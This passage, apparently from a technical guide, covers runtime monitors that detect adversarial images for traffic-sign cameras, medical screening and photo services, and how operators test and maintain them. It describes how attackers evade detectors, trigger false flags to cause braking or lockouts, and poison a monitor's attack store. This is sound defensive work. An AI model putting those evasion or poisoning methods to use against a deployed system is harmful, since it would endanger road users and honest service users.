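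| Ask for another image | A camera or user that can supply one | 33 ms for the next frame, minutes in a clinic | A delay | Another attempt |
| Pass the image to a person | Reviewers | Seconds to hours | The reviewer's time | Overloads the reviewers |
| Use a second model or sensor | A source with different weaknesses | Milliseconds | Extra computation | Little, unless one attack fools both |
| Recover the right label | A correction method | 3 ms to 40 s | May replace a right label with a wrong one | A new way to cause errors |
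| Slow down or stop | Room to do so safely | Seconds | A delay, or a collision from behind | Can halt vehicles |
| Log silently | Storage | Immediate | Almost nothing | This attack succeeds |
| Limit or ban the account | Accounts that are hard to replace | Immediate | An honest user loses the service | Can get another user banned |

### Refusing and asking again

A refusal, or abstention, is safe only if something else can take over. A well-documented example from medical imaging is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in four photographs of the retina. A separate algorithm checks the quality of the photographs within seconds, and the operator retakes them if necessary. After three failures, the system recommends eye drops to widen the pupils. If the photographs are still too poor, it reports "insufficient quality", and the patient should see an eye specialist.

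In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, in primary care. About 65% of patients needed no retry, while 24% needed three or more. Of 852 patients, 33 never got a result, and 10 of them had the disease. A clinic that treated "no result" as "healthy" would have missed those 10 cases.

Refusals are much more common without retries. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same system in a German hospital, where staff used no eye drops and did not retake photographs after submitting them. The refusal rate was 26% (228 of 875 patients), compared with 4% in the trial. The two groups of patients differed, so retries may not explain the whole gap. The rate was about 60% for eyes clouded by cataracts, so an operator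 should check the refusal rate for each kind of input as well as the average.

The time a retry takes depends on who or what supplies the image. In Hunfeld and colleagues' study, one examiner needed two to four minutes for a set of four photographs. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a trial with young patients, photography took about ten minutes, including any retakes. The sign camera delivers another frame after 33 milliseconds, but a sticker on the sign will be in that frame too, so a retry helps the car only if the attack fails from some distances or angles.

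Harmless changes can also cause refusals. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested URejectron, a method that learns which inputs to refuse, on photographs of traffic signs. It refused all the images they had altered slightly and harmlessly, for example by making them brighter, so a car with such a monitor might get no labels for signs on a sunny day.

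### Asking a person or a second source

If a flagged image matches a stored region, the monitor can show a reviewer the region's source image, its correct label and the model's wrong label. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the two images show the same thing. A detector's flag comes with no such example, so the reviewer has to label the image from scratch.

Katz and colleagues designed DEM, their noise-based detector for aircraft systems, around such reviews. They argue that a well-trained network is usually right, so experts save most of their effort by examining only the flagged outputs. The saving depends on the false-alarm rate. If each review takes 30 seconds, one person can handle 120 images an hour, and the 5,400 false flags an hour from the earlier example would need 45 reviewers. For a moving car, even one review takes too long, because at 50 km/h the car travels more than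 400 metres in 30 seconds.

A second model can check the input within milliseconds, but as the earlier transfer test showed, images made to fool one network often fool another. A map or another kind of sensor is a better check because an altered picture does not affect it. If the map and the camera give different speed limits, the car can keep to the lower one until it has better evidence.

### Logging and banning

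Silent logging suits weak evidence because a false alarm only takes up storage. It also lets the operator investigate the input later without revealing anything to the attacker. However, the system still uses the model's answer, so logging alone cannot protect a car from a misread sign.

Banning an account requires much stronger evidence than logging a query. Suppose the monitor flags 0.1% of benign queries and the service closes an account after one flag. An honest user who uploads 1,000 pictures then has a 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> = 63% chance of losing the account. If the service waits for ten flags, the chance falls to about one in nine million, assuming that false alarms are independent. Often they aren't, because someone who uploads stills from one video may trigger a flag with each still. Limiting the number of queries per hour is a milder first step, and it also slows an attack that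 needs thousands of queries.

### Slowing down and stopping

Aviation engineers have documented fallbacks, the safe actions a system takes when its model cannot be trusted. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft. The network estimates the position of the runway's centre line from camera images. Three conventional monitors estimate it independently, using GPS, a line-detection program and motion sensors. The system relies on the monitor with the most certain estimate and issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT.

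SLOW prevents many unnecessary stops. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the system resumes normal operation.

The same approach would help the sign camera. With gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 12 metres from 30 km/h. Over the next 20 metres, the camera takes about 72 frames at 30 km/h, compared with 43 at 50 km/h, so the car has more evidence to act on.

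Many wrong outputs have no serious consequences, so a fallback should respond mainly to those that do. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) trained a detector on images that would eventually lead a simulated aircraft off the runway, rather than on all prediction errors. When the detector flags an image, the aircraft can switch to GPS or slow down. If it slows down, it resumes normal speed once an image appears safe and stops if the failures continue.

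*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tests a simpler design, in which a simulated aircraft brakes to a stop when its monitor raises an alarm. The monitor's threshold came from 100 recorded runs, and the test covered another 900. The monitor raised almost no false alarms, and over 80% of the stopped runs would otherwise have failed. None of the runs included an attack. The aircraft could also stop safely because the runway was empty, whereas a car that brakes hard in traffic may cause a crash.

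### Retraining the model for one image

If the system needs a label immediately, it can try to recover the right one. Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, do this by briefly retraining the classifier before it answers. The operator first attacks the training images and stores the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, alongside the clean images. For each new image, the method then:

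1. finds the nearest stored examples, comparing activations in a deep layer of the network (1,024 examples for CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for ImageNet)
2. trains the network on these examples, and stops when the error on a held-out fifth of them no longer falls
3. classifies the new image with the adapted weights
4. trains briefly on ordinary training images to undo side effects, and keeps the resulting weights for the next image

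The stored adversarial examples are essential. In one test, the nearest clean neighbours of an altered car picture were mostly trucks, so training on them would have reinforced the wrong label. Adversarial examples near the same point come from many classes and are correctly labelled, so their misleading patterns no longer predict any one label and the network learns to ignore those patterns.

Runtime masking and cleansing greatly improved accuracy against attackers who targeted only the original model. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 6.7% to 87.5%. On ImageNet, it rose from 8.5% to 62.4%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. Defending against a new attack requires only new stored examples, not a new model. But the method adds about one second per CIFAR-10 image and 20 to 40 seconds per ImageNet image, in which time a car at 50 km/h would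 travel 280 to 560 metres.

The accuracy fell sharply in tests with informed attackers. Wu and colleagues themselves found that it dropped to 14.9% if the attacker knew every image the model had adapted to, an assumption they considered unrealistic. Chen, Wu and colleagues then tested the method against an attacker who knew how it worked but had no access to the defender's intermediate models.

| CIFAR-10 test, budget of 8/255 | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with the method |
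|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, attacker unaware of the method | 6.7% | 87.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, attacker who knew all earlier images | 6.7% | 14.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, attacker unaware of the method | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, informed attacker | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, informed attacker, robustly trained model | 44.3% | 39.6% |

In the last row, the model would have been safer without the method. An extended version that also updates the stored examples did no better. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) reports that the extended version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 60.7% to 4.8%.

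Other defences that adapt at run time have similar problems. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine, some of which clean up the image instead of changing the model. None was significantly better than a good fixed model, and four weakened the robust model they were meant to protect. The defences also made classification 2 to 518 times slower, so a classifier that normally takes 15 milliseconds would take between 30 milliseconds and nearly 8 seconds per frame.

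Retraining also invalidates the proofs for the certified regions in a monitor's region store, because those proofs hold only for the original weights. An operator who tries this method should therefore run it on a separate copy of the model.

### Correcting the activations

FIRE, a newer method, changes the activations for the flagged image without changing the model's weights. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) built it in *Kill it with FIRE* to counter backdoor attacks, in which the planted pattern is called a trigger. They point out that a car cannot just ignore a sign with a suspicious sticker, because it still has to interpret the sign.

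FIRE relies on the trigger shifting the activations in roughly the same direction for every image. It estimates this direction in two ways. The first is the average activation vector of the flagged images minus that of about 100 clean images. The second compares the flagged images with blurred and recoloured copies of themselves, since such changes tend to damage the trigger more than the rest of the picture. The estimated direction is

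*b* = ½(*μ*<sub>flagged</sub> − *μ*<sub>clean</sub>) + ½(*μ*<sub>flagged</sub> − *μ*<sub>altered copies</sub>),

where each *μ* is an average activation vector. FIRE subtracts *b* from the new image's activation vector and runs the remaining layers.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons, and their average activations are (6, 4, 3) for flagged images, (2, 4, 1) for clean ones and (4, 4, 3) for the altered copies. The flagged average differs from the other two by (4, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0), and the mean of these differences is *b* = (3, 0, 1). Subtracting *b* from a flagged image's activations of (7, 3, 3) gives (4, 3, 2). FIRE tries this correction at several layers, from first to last, and returns the first label that differs from the original. If none changes the label, it keeps the original.

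Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE with ZIP, which uses an image-generating model to remove the trigger, on 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. ZIP was usually better on the first flagged image, but by the tenth, FIRE was better in all 21 cases. The table gives the share of images with triggers that were labelled correctly in four of the traffic-sign tests.

| Trigger | No defence | ZIP | FIRE, first image | FIRE, tenth image |
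|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 3.7% | 6.3% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| Pattern blended into the picture (Blended) | 0.3% | 31.3% | 34.6% | 61.9% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 7.1% | 31.3% | 20.3% | 42.3% |
| Pattern that varies with the image (InputAware) | 6.2% | 50.4% | 71.2% | 61.9% |

The estimate usually improves as more flagged images arrive, but in three of the seven traffic-sign tests, accuracy was lower on the tenth image than on the first. Even in the best result in the table, 13% of the signs still have a wrong label, so a car should not treat the corrected label as certain.

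FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds for ZIP. The test images were small, so the sign camera's frames would probably take longer. ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture and pads its edges, took 3 to 5 milliseconds. On traffic signs, it recovered the right label for 92% of images with one kind of trigger but only 4% with another.

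False flags are a more serious problem. When 20% of the flagged images were clean, FIRE's accuracy on the tenth image fell by an average of 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10. That figure covers only images with triggers. A falsely flagged clean image usually starts with the right label, and FIRE replaces that label as soon as any correction produces a different one. In the earlier sign-camera example, only one flag in about 53,000 was real, so nearly all the images sent to FIRE would be clean, and FIRE should therefore run only after stronger checks.

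It is also unclear how well FIRE would work on ordinary adversarial examples, which don't necessarily share a direction. Trapdoors may be a better fit, because the owner plants them and can compare each image with and without the pattern. Using such pairs and choosing the best layer for each attack, Ahlers and colleagues recovered the right label for 84% to 98% of images in six of the seven traffic-sign tests. However, an attack that lands near a trapdoor does not reproduce its exact pattern, and nobody seems to have tested FIRE with trapdoors.

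### Attacks that use the flags

An attacker may want to cause false flags instead of avoiding real ones. In *Hack The Box*, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021) showed that small changes to valid images could make a monitor based on activation boxes reject them, even though the classifier's label stayed the same. They give the example of a face-recognition system that locks out a legitimate user, which is a form of denial-of-service attack.

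Human review is easy to overload. Suppose reviewers can check 500 photographs an hour and normally receive 300. If an attacker adds 1,000 harmless photographs an hour that trigger flags, the queue grows by 800 an hour. After five hours, 4,000 photographs are waiting, and a new one waits eight hours. A separate queue for each account, or a limit on reviews per account, keeps most of the delay away from other users.

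A single sticker could trigger a flag in every passing car. If a flag alone makes a car brake hard, an attacker can use the monitor to cause crashes without fooling the classifier. A car should confirm the flag with another source before it brakes hard.

An attacker who sees a refusal also learns that the monitor flagged that particular image, and can infer from a normal answer that it probably did not. The service can reveal less by using the same error message for refusals and ordinary faults, or by waiting some time after a flag before closing the account. But to hide the flag completely, the service has to answer the query, which gives the attacker what they wanted. Refusals stopped every attack in Blacklight's original tests, so they may be worthwhile against an attacker who needs thousands of answers, despite the information they reveal.

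### Comparing the costs of acting and not acting

The right action depends on how likely the flag is to be real and on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is real, *h* the harm that the action would prevent in that case, and *c* the cost of the action, which the system pays whether or not the flag is real. The system should act if

*ph* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*h*.

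Suppose a crash costs $1,000,000, and a car that drives through a stop sign crashes one time in 100. Continuing then costs an average of $10,000 if the flag is correct. If hard braking causes a crash one time in 2,000, it costs an average of $500. Assume that slowing down gently costs $1 in lost time and prevents 60% of the harm.

A photo-sharing service has different costs. Its classifier blocks forbidden pictures, and an attacker may alter one so that the classifier allows it. Suppose publishing such a picture causes $50 of harm, while holding a picture for review costs $0.50. All these figures are invented to illustrate the rule.

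| Action | Cost of acting | Harm prevented if the flag is real | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes hard | $500 | $10,000 | 5% |
| Car slows down gently | $1 | $6,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Service holds the photograph | $0.50 | $50 | 1% |

If 2% of flags are real, the expected harm from continuing to drive is 0.02 × $10,000 = $200, which is less than the $500 cost of hard braking. If the car can only brake hard or continue, it should continue. For the photograph, the expected harm from publishing is 0.02 × $50 = $1, which is more than the $0.50 cost of a review, so the service should hold it for review. A missed attack would do more harm in the car's case, but hard braking is also far more dangerous than delaying a photograph.

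A milder response can be justified at a lower probability that the alarm is real. In the earlier example with one result per approach to a sign, about one alarm in 1,200 was real. That is too few to justify hard braking or holding a photograph, but enough for the car to slow down. The likely harm from braking or not braking also varies from moment to moment. If pedestrians near the crossing raise the chance of a crash to one in ten, the threshold for hard braking falls from 5% to 0.5%. A lorry close behind the car would raise the threshold.

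The value of *p* is the weakest part of the calculation. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that existing guarantees for systems with a monitor and a fallback assume that the monitor makes either no errors or random ones. An attacker can cause errors deliberately. If someone finds a harmless sticker that triggers the detector, *p* may fall from 2% to almost zero on that street, while the operator's tests still give 2%. The operator should recalculate *p* when flags suddenly become more common, and should limit the damage a false flag can do in case the estimate is wrong.

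### Matching the response to the evidence

A monitor with several checks can use a stronger response for stronger evidence.

| Evidence | Sign camera | Photo-sharing service |
|---|---|---|
| Match in a certified region | Use the source image's label | Block the picture if the source image is forbidden |
| High detector score | Slow down, and check the map and the next frames | Hold the picture for review |
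| Weak detector score | Log it and keep checking | Publish it, log the score and review a sample later |

When an input matches a certified region, the monitor can recover by looking up the correct label of the region's source image, which the operator already knows. If the perturbation budget is small, that label is also correct for the flagged image. The lookup does not require retraining the model or correcting its activations. An attacker gains little by triggering a match on purpose, because the monitor then supplies the correct label.

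This applies only to exact matches, and only if the model's weights have not changed since the proof. If the frame lies in the tolerance margin around a region, or the weights have changed, the system should treat the match like a high detector score. A high score justifies actions that are easy to reverse, such as slowing down, until a second source confirms or contradicts it.

The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. If the car speeds up after every unflagged frame, a detector that flags every other frame will make it brake and accelerate repeatedly. The car could stay at the lower speed until it has passed the sign or a second source has confirmed the label. A web service can lift a limit on an account after a set period without flags, so that a few false alarms do not restrict an honest user forever.

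## Testing the monitor and keeping it current

The right response to a flag depends on the monitor's error rates, so an operator has to measure them before deployment and again after every change. The six tests below start with ordinary driving and end with the computer under full load.

### Clean recordings and stored attacks

The first test uses clean data from the place where the monitor will work. For the sign camera, these are recordings from the same camera behind the same windscreen, including worn signs, low sun and harmless stickers. The operator should choose thresholds on one set of recordings and count false alarms on another. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, chose their detector's thresholds on images they had used for nothing else. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured rates between 5.1% and 5.6% on three collections of test images.

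The rate of false flags can change in a new location. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) therefore tests its detector on images from a different dataset than the one used for its features. A carmaker that sets thresholds in Germany and sells cars in Spain should run a similar test. Passing shows that the monitor raises few false flags in the recorded conditions, but a monitor that never flags anything would also pass.

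Next, the operator replays every stored attack as a file through the complete system, and all of them should match. The operator should also try images at the corners of each box, which should match, and images one grey level outside it, which should not. A missed match usually means a software fault, such as an outdated index or a different resizing program. These tests show that the lookup works but provide no evidence about attacks outside the store. Printed copies held up to the camera need a separate test with a much lower target match rate, because camera noise moves nearly every image out of its region.

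### New images and new kinds of attack

In the third test, the operator runs the attacks used in development on new images. These images should show different physical signs from the ones used in development, because two frames from the same approach to a sign are almost identical. Only attacks that fool the classifier should count. Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 successful attacks per test and checked that each one produced the intended wrong label within the perturbation budget.

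Each stored region covers only one source image, so a good test result comes from the detectors, not the region store. That result applies only to attackers who use the same tools as the test.

The fourth test uses kinds of attack that the developers withheld from the monitor's design and training. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which describes a detector that uses a graph of the network's internal computation, distinguishes this from training on a mixture of attacks and testing on each of them. The mixed test shows that one detector can handle several known attacks, but not that it can handle an unseen one. *NeuroTrace* also reports a stricter test, in which a detector trained on attacks with full access to the model is tested on attacks without that access, and vice versa.

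The withheld attacks should differ substantially from the known ones. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* reports strong results for a detector trained only on PGD and tested on four other attacks. One of the four, MI-FGSM, takes many small steps along the model's gradients, as PGD does, so it is a fairly easy test for a detector trained on PGD.

Some attacks are hard to detect even when the detector was trained on attacks of the same kind. *FeatureLens* (2025) tested two existing detectors on the kind of attack each had been trained on. They performed reasonably well on gradient-based attacks but much worse on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. An operator should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of attack.

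For the sign camera, the withheld set could include an attack limited by L2 distance, a printed patch and a lighting attack. Once the developers change the monitor in response to the results, they need new withheld attacks for the next test. A pass is some evidence that the monitor will catch other new attacks, but real attackers may use methods unlike any in the test.

### Why tests with unaware attackers overrate a monitor

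An attacker who does not know about the monitor tries only to change the classifier's label and has no reason to avoid the side effects that the monitor detects. Testing with such attacks therefore measures how noticeable an attack is when the attacker is not trying to hide it.

An adaptive attacker needs to find only one image that fools both the classifier and the monitor. A frame has roughly 10<sup>143,640</sup> permitted variants. If only one in 10<sup>1,000</sup> of them fooled the classifier, and the monitor flagged 99.9% of those, about 10<sup>142,637</sup> images would still fool both. A high detection rate on typical attacks does not show that the remaining images are hard to find.

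Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call defending against attackers who don't know about the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and to try as hard as possible to break it themselves. Running public attack programs with default settings is not enough, because their developers tuned them against older defences.

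Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured how detectors perform against attacks aimed directly at them. They tested four standard detectors, two based on the classifier's output scores and two on its activations. They also tested their own, a second network that checks how well the image supports the classifier's label, which they had trained on attacks designed to fool both it and the classifier. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector missed, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

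| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard detectors, L-infinity attack | 98–100% | 97–99% | 99.7–100% |
| Second network, L-infinity attack | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Second network, L2 attack | 96% | 95% | 38% |

The standard detectors had AUROCs between 0.6% and 37%, which is worse than guessing: they usually scored attacks as less suspicious than clean images. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, removing the training on adaptive attacks raised the second network's miss rate from 54% to 99.8%. Even with this training, the network missed most L-infinity attacks and, on two of the three datasets, nearly all L2 attacks.

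NIST describes two evaluations of published defences, one that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. It recommends that researchers try to break their own mitigations, but notes that this is difficult and time-consuming, which often leads to weaker tests.

For the fifth test, an operator should therefore hire people from outside the design team, who have less reason to want the monitor to pass. The testers need the model's weights, the monitor's code and thresholds, the region store, and a written threat model that states the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and abilities. An attack that exceeds the stated perturbation budget may reveal a real danger, but it does not disprove a claim limited to that budget.

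If the outside team finds no successful attack, the operator knows only that this team failed in the time available. Random trials can't replace deliberate attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

### Worst-case latency and a sample report

The sixth test measures how long the slowest frames take under heavy load. The operator replays an approach in which every frame triggers every check, with the full region store in memory, the car's other software running and the processor hot. The results should include the longest time and the number of missed deadlines, not only an average such as the 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image that Vashagh and Razavi-Far report. Meeting every deadline shows only that the computer can handle this load, so the operator should repeat the test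 when the store grows.

The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Test | Inputs | Result | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 3,000 approaches to signs | False alarms on 120 (4%) | At most 5% | Pass |
| Stored attacks | 10,000 files | 10,000 flagged | All | Pass |
| Known attacks, new images | 2,000 successful attacks | 1,840 flagged (92%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Withheld attacks | 2,000 successful attacks | 1,060 flagged (53%), 21% for the worst kind | At least 50% for every kind | Fail |
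| Adaptive attacks by an outside team | 200 successful attacks in four weeks | 14 flagged (7%) | At least 50% | Fail |
| Latency under load | 1,000 approaches of 65 frames | Longest time 31 ms | Below 33 ms | Pass |

Combining the four attack tests would give a detection rate of 91% (12,914 of 14,200), mainly because the easy replays outnumber everything else. This monitor would help against known attacks and common tools, but the operator could not rely on it against an informed attacker.

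### Proving regions again after an update

New weights can invalidate a certified region, and so can quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs faster. Some changes leave the region valid. In the earlier two-pixel example, the neuron's weight was 4, and the model mislabels everything in the box as long as that weight stays below 5.5, so rounding it from 4.2 to 4 would be harmless to the region's validity. In a large network, only a new proof can confirm that a region is still valid.

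If a preprocessing step that runs after the region lookup changes, such as pixel scaling, the old proof no longer applies. If a step that runs before the lookup changes, such as frame resizing, the proof remains valid, but a known attack may now fall outside its region.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof even when the model has not changed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them. Ordinary networks are probably less prone to this, because nobody designed them to mislead a verifier.

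*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests using quantised networks to avoid floating point errors. The verifier must then analyse the quantised network that runs in the car, not the original. The operator should record the model version, number format, software and processor with each region, and the monitor should treat a region as uncertified if any of these differ from what the car is running.

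PARADE, by Dimitrov and colleagues, took about two minutes to prove a region of pixel changes. For 10,000 regions, the total is

10,000 × 2 = 20,000 minutes ≈ 333 hours ≈ 14 days

on one machine, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes on 100 machines. Regions of rotations and similar distortions took about 20 minutes each, so 10,000 of them would take 139 days on one machine or 33 hours on 100. These times are for images of 32 × 32 pixels. A classifier for the sign camera's frames would take longer, if a verifier could handle it at all.

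A quick check can remove many old regions first. The operator runs the new model on one stored adversarial image from each of the 10,000 regions, which takes two and a half minutes at 15 milliseconds per image. If the new model labels an image correctly, the operator can drop that region, because it is no longer entirely adversarial. Shan and colleagues found that at most 3% of adversarial images still worked after they added trapdoors. At that rate, 300 regions would remain, and proving them again would take ten hours on one machine. The operator would then need new attacks to find the new model's weaknesses. All of this should happen before the new model is installed in the cars.

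Detectors that use activations also need checking after the classifier is updated. *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, describes how to transfer a detector from one network to another. Its main measure is AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so an operator would still have to set new thresholds using clean recordings.

### Drift in the false-alarm rate

Snow, a scratched windscreen or a new sign design can change the monitor's false-alarm rate even if the software stays the same. When attacks are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so an operator can track the false-alarm rate by counting flags.

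One car provides too little data for this. At 40 approaches an hour and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it produces about 20 false alarms in ten hours, and chance alone could easily make that 12 or 28. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day makes 40,000 approaches and produces about 2,000 false alarms a day. The operator should compare each day's count with the normal variation between days, because approaches are not independent in practice. If they were, the standard deviation would be √(40,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 44, and 2,200 false alarms in a day would be a clear warning. Separate counts for each region and camera version help locate the cause of an unusual count.

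A sudden rise in flagged frames could be an attack, so the operator should inspect a sample of them before raising a threshold. Otherwise, an attacker could send many harmless images that trigger flags, wait for the operator to raise the threshold, and then send the real attack.

Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics* (2019) that operators should respond to attack campaigns rather than single suspicious inputs. In their simple mathematical model, a classifier was 93% accurate under normal conditions. Reversing its answer whenever a detector flagged the input as suspicious lowered its accuracy to 79%, because the detector was based on the assumption that half of all inputs were difficult. They proposed changing the decision rule only during a campaign, using corrections prepared in advance. This works only if the operator can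 recognise a campaign early and distinguish it from drift.

### Removing old entries

A region should expire when no car still runs the model version it belongs to. Uncertified entries, such as balls around collected examples, should also have a review date, because they can cause false alarms as roads and signs change. The operator can immediately remove an entry that repeatedly flags clean frames.

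A lack of recent matches is a weaker reason to remove an entry, since an attacker may reuse an old image years later. If the store becomes too large for the car, the operator can archive entries without recent matches. Keeping the source and attack images lets the operator recompute the region.

### Poisoned submissions

If an operator accepts attack reports from fleet customers, researchers or other companies, someone could poison the store by adding false entries to make the monitor fail. According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted the automatic generation of signatures for computer worms.

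Suppose someone submits an ordinary photograph of a speed-limit sign and claims it is an altered stop sign. The verifier may easily prove that the model labels every nearby image "speed limit", but this correct proof does not show that the label is wrong. If the monitor uses the entry, it will replace a correct "speed limit" with "stop" and could make the car brake.

Each submission should therefore pass several checks before it enters the store:

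- The source image comes from the operator's own collection, and the altered image is within the perturbation budget of it.
- Two people label the source image without seeing the submitter's claim.
- The new region matches no frame in a large set of clean recordings.
- A small group of cars logs matches for a trial period without acting on them.

The operator should also sign each update cryptographically, so that a car accepts only genuine entries, and should keep the previous version in case an error gets through.

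### Protecting the store

The region store is a list of working attacks on the operator's model. Carlini and colleagues give two conditions for a secret that a defence relies on: the defender can easily replace it, and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A random salt can meet both conditions, but a region store does not meet the first, because the model's weaknesses remain after a leak and removing them requires retraining. It may not meet the second either, since the monitor's responses can reveal which images the store covers.

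The harm from leaking the store of adversarial images depends on whether the attacker also has the classifier. Someone who takes apart a car can extract both, and could then find attacks without the store. For a web service that keeps its weights private, a leaked store would save an attacker thousands of queries, so the service should keep the store on its own servers and log every access. The images may also fool similar models at other companies, so sharing stores is risky.

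Encryption and restricted access make a leak less likely, but the operator also needs a plan in case one happens. The plan could include retraining the classifier on the leaked images with their correct labels, computing new regions, and, until the update is ready, slowing the car after high detector scores.

### Legal and standards duties

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires security measures for high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and data poisoning, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. These systems must also stay accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, so a test before launch is not enough. Article 15 does not prescribe a runtime monitor or a minimum detection rate. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Nolte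 et al. identified shortcomings in these provisions and aimed to inform the standards and measurement methods that would make them more precise.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the application of Article 15 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Routine additions to a region store would probably not count as such a change, but a new classifier might.

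Article 15 will not apply directly to the sign camera. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the motor-vehicle laws in Section B, and the AI Act leaves most requirements for Section B products to sector-specific laws. Vehicle rules could still impose similar duties on carmakers. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 15 could apply directly to a high-risk system that reads retinal photographs, unless the Commission limits the duty because medical-device law already gives equal protection.

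NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a taxonomy of attacks and defences and creates no legal duties. It calls for tests against strong adaptive attacks. It also names three kinds of defence that have proved resilient, none of which is a detector: robust training, classifying many noisy copies of an image, and formal verification.

Katz and colleagues report that the European aviation regulator, EASA, includes robustness to adversarial conditions in its plan for trustworthy AI, and that regulators consider DO-178, the usual guidelines for certifying aircraft software, unsuitable for neural networks. The acceptable probability of the most serious failures is at most one in a billion per operating hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous operation. Katz and colleagues instead propose checking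 each output as it occurs, but their monitor, DEM, is a proof of concept.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Some companies already monitor deployed classifiers in simpler ways. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing websites that sent 4,600 uncertain images to security analysts. Researchers found that 100 of them, about 2%, were adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimising the pixels. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. A monitor using regions built from changes of a few grey levels would probably have caught very few of these attempts.

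Neither case involved certified regions, and it is unclear whether any operator uses a store of them in a live monitor. Cost is one reason to doubt that any does. NIST notes that industries such as aviation use formal proofs mainly where regulations require them, and Article 15 does not require certified regions. Another reason for doubt is that regions are difficult to certify for large networks.
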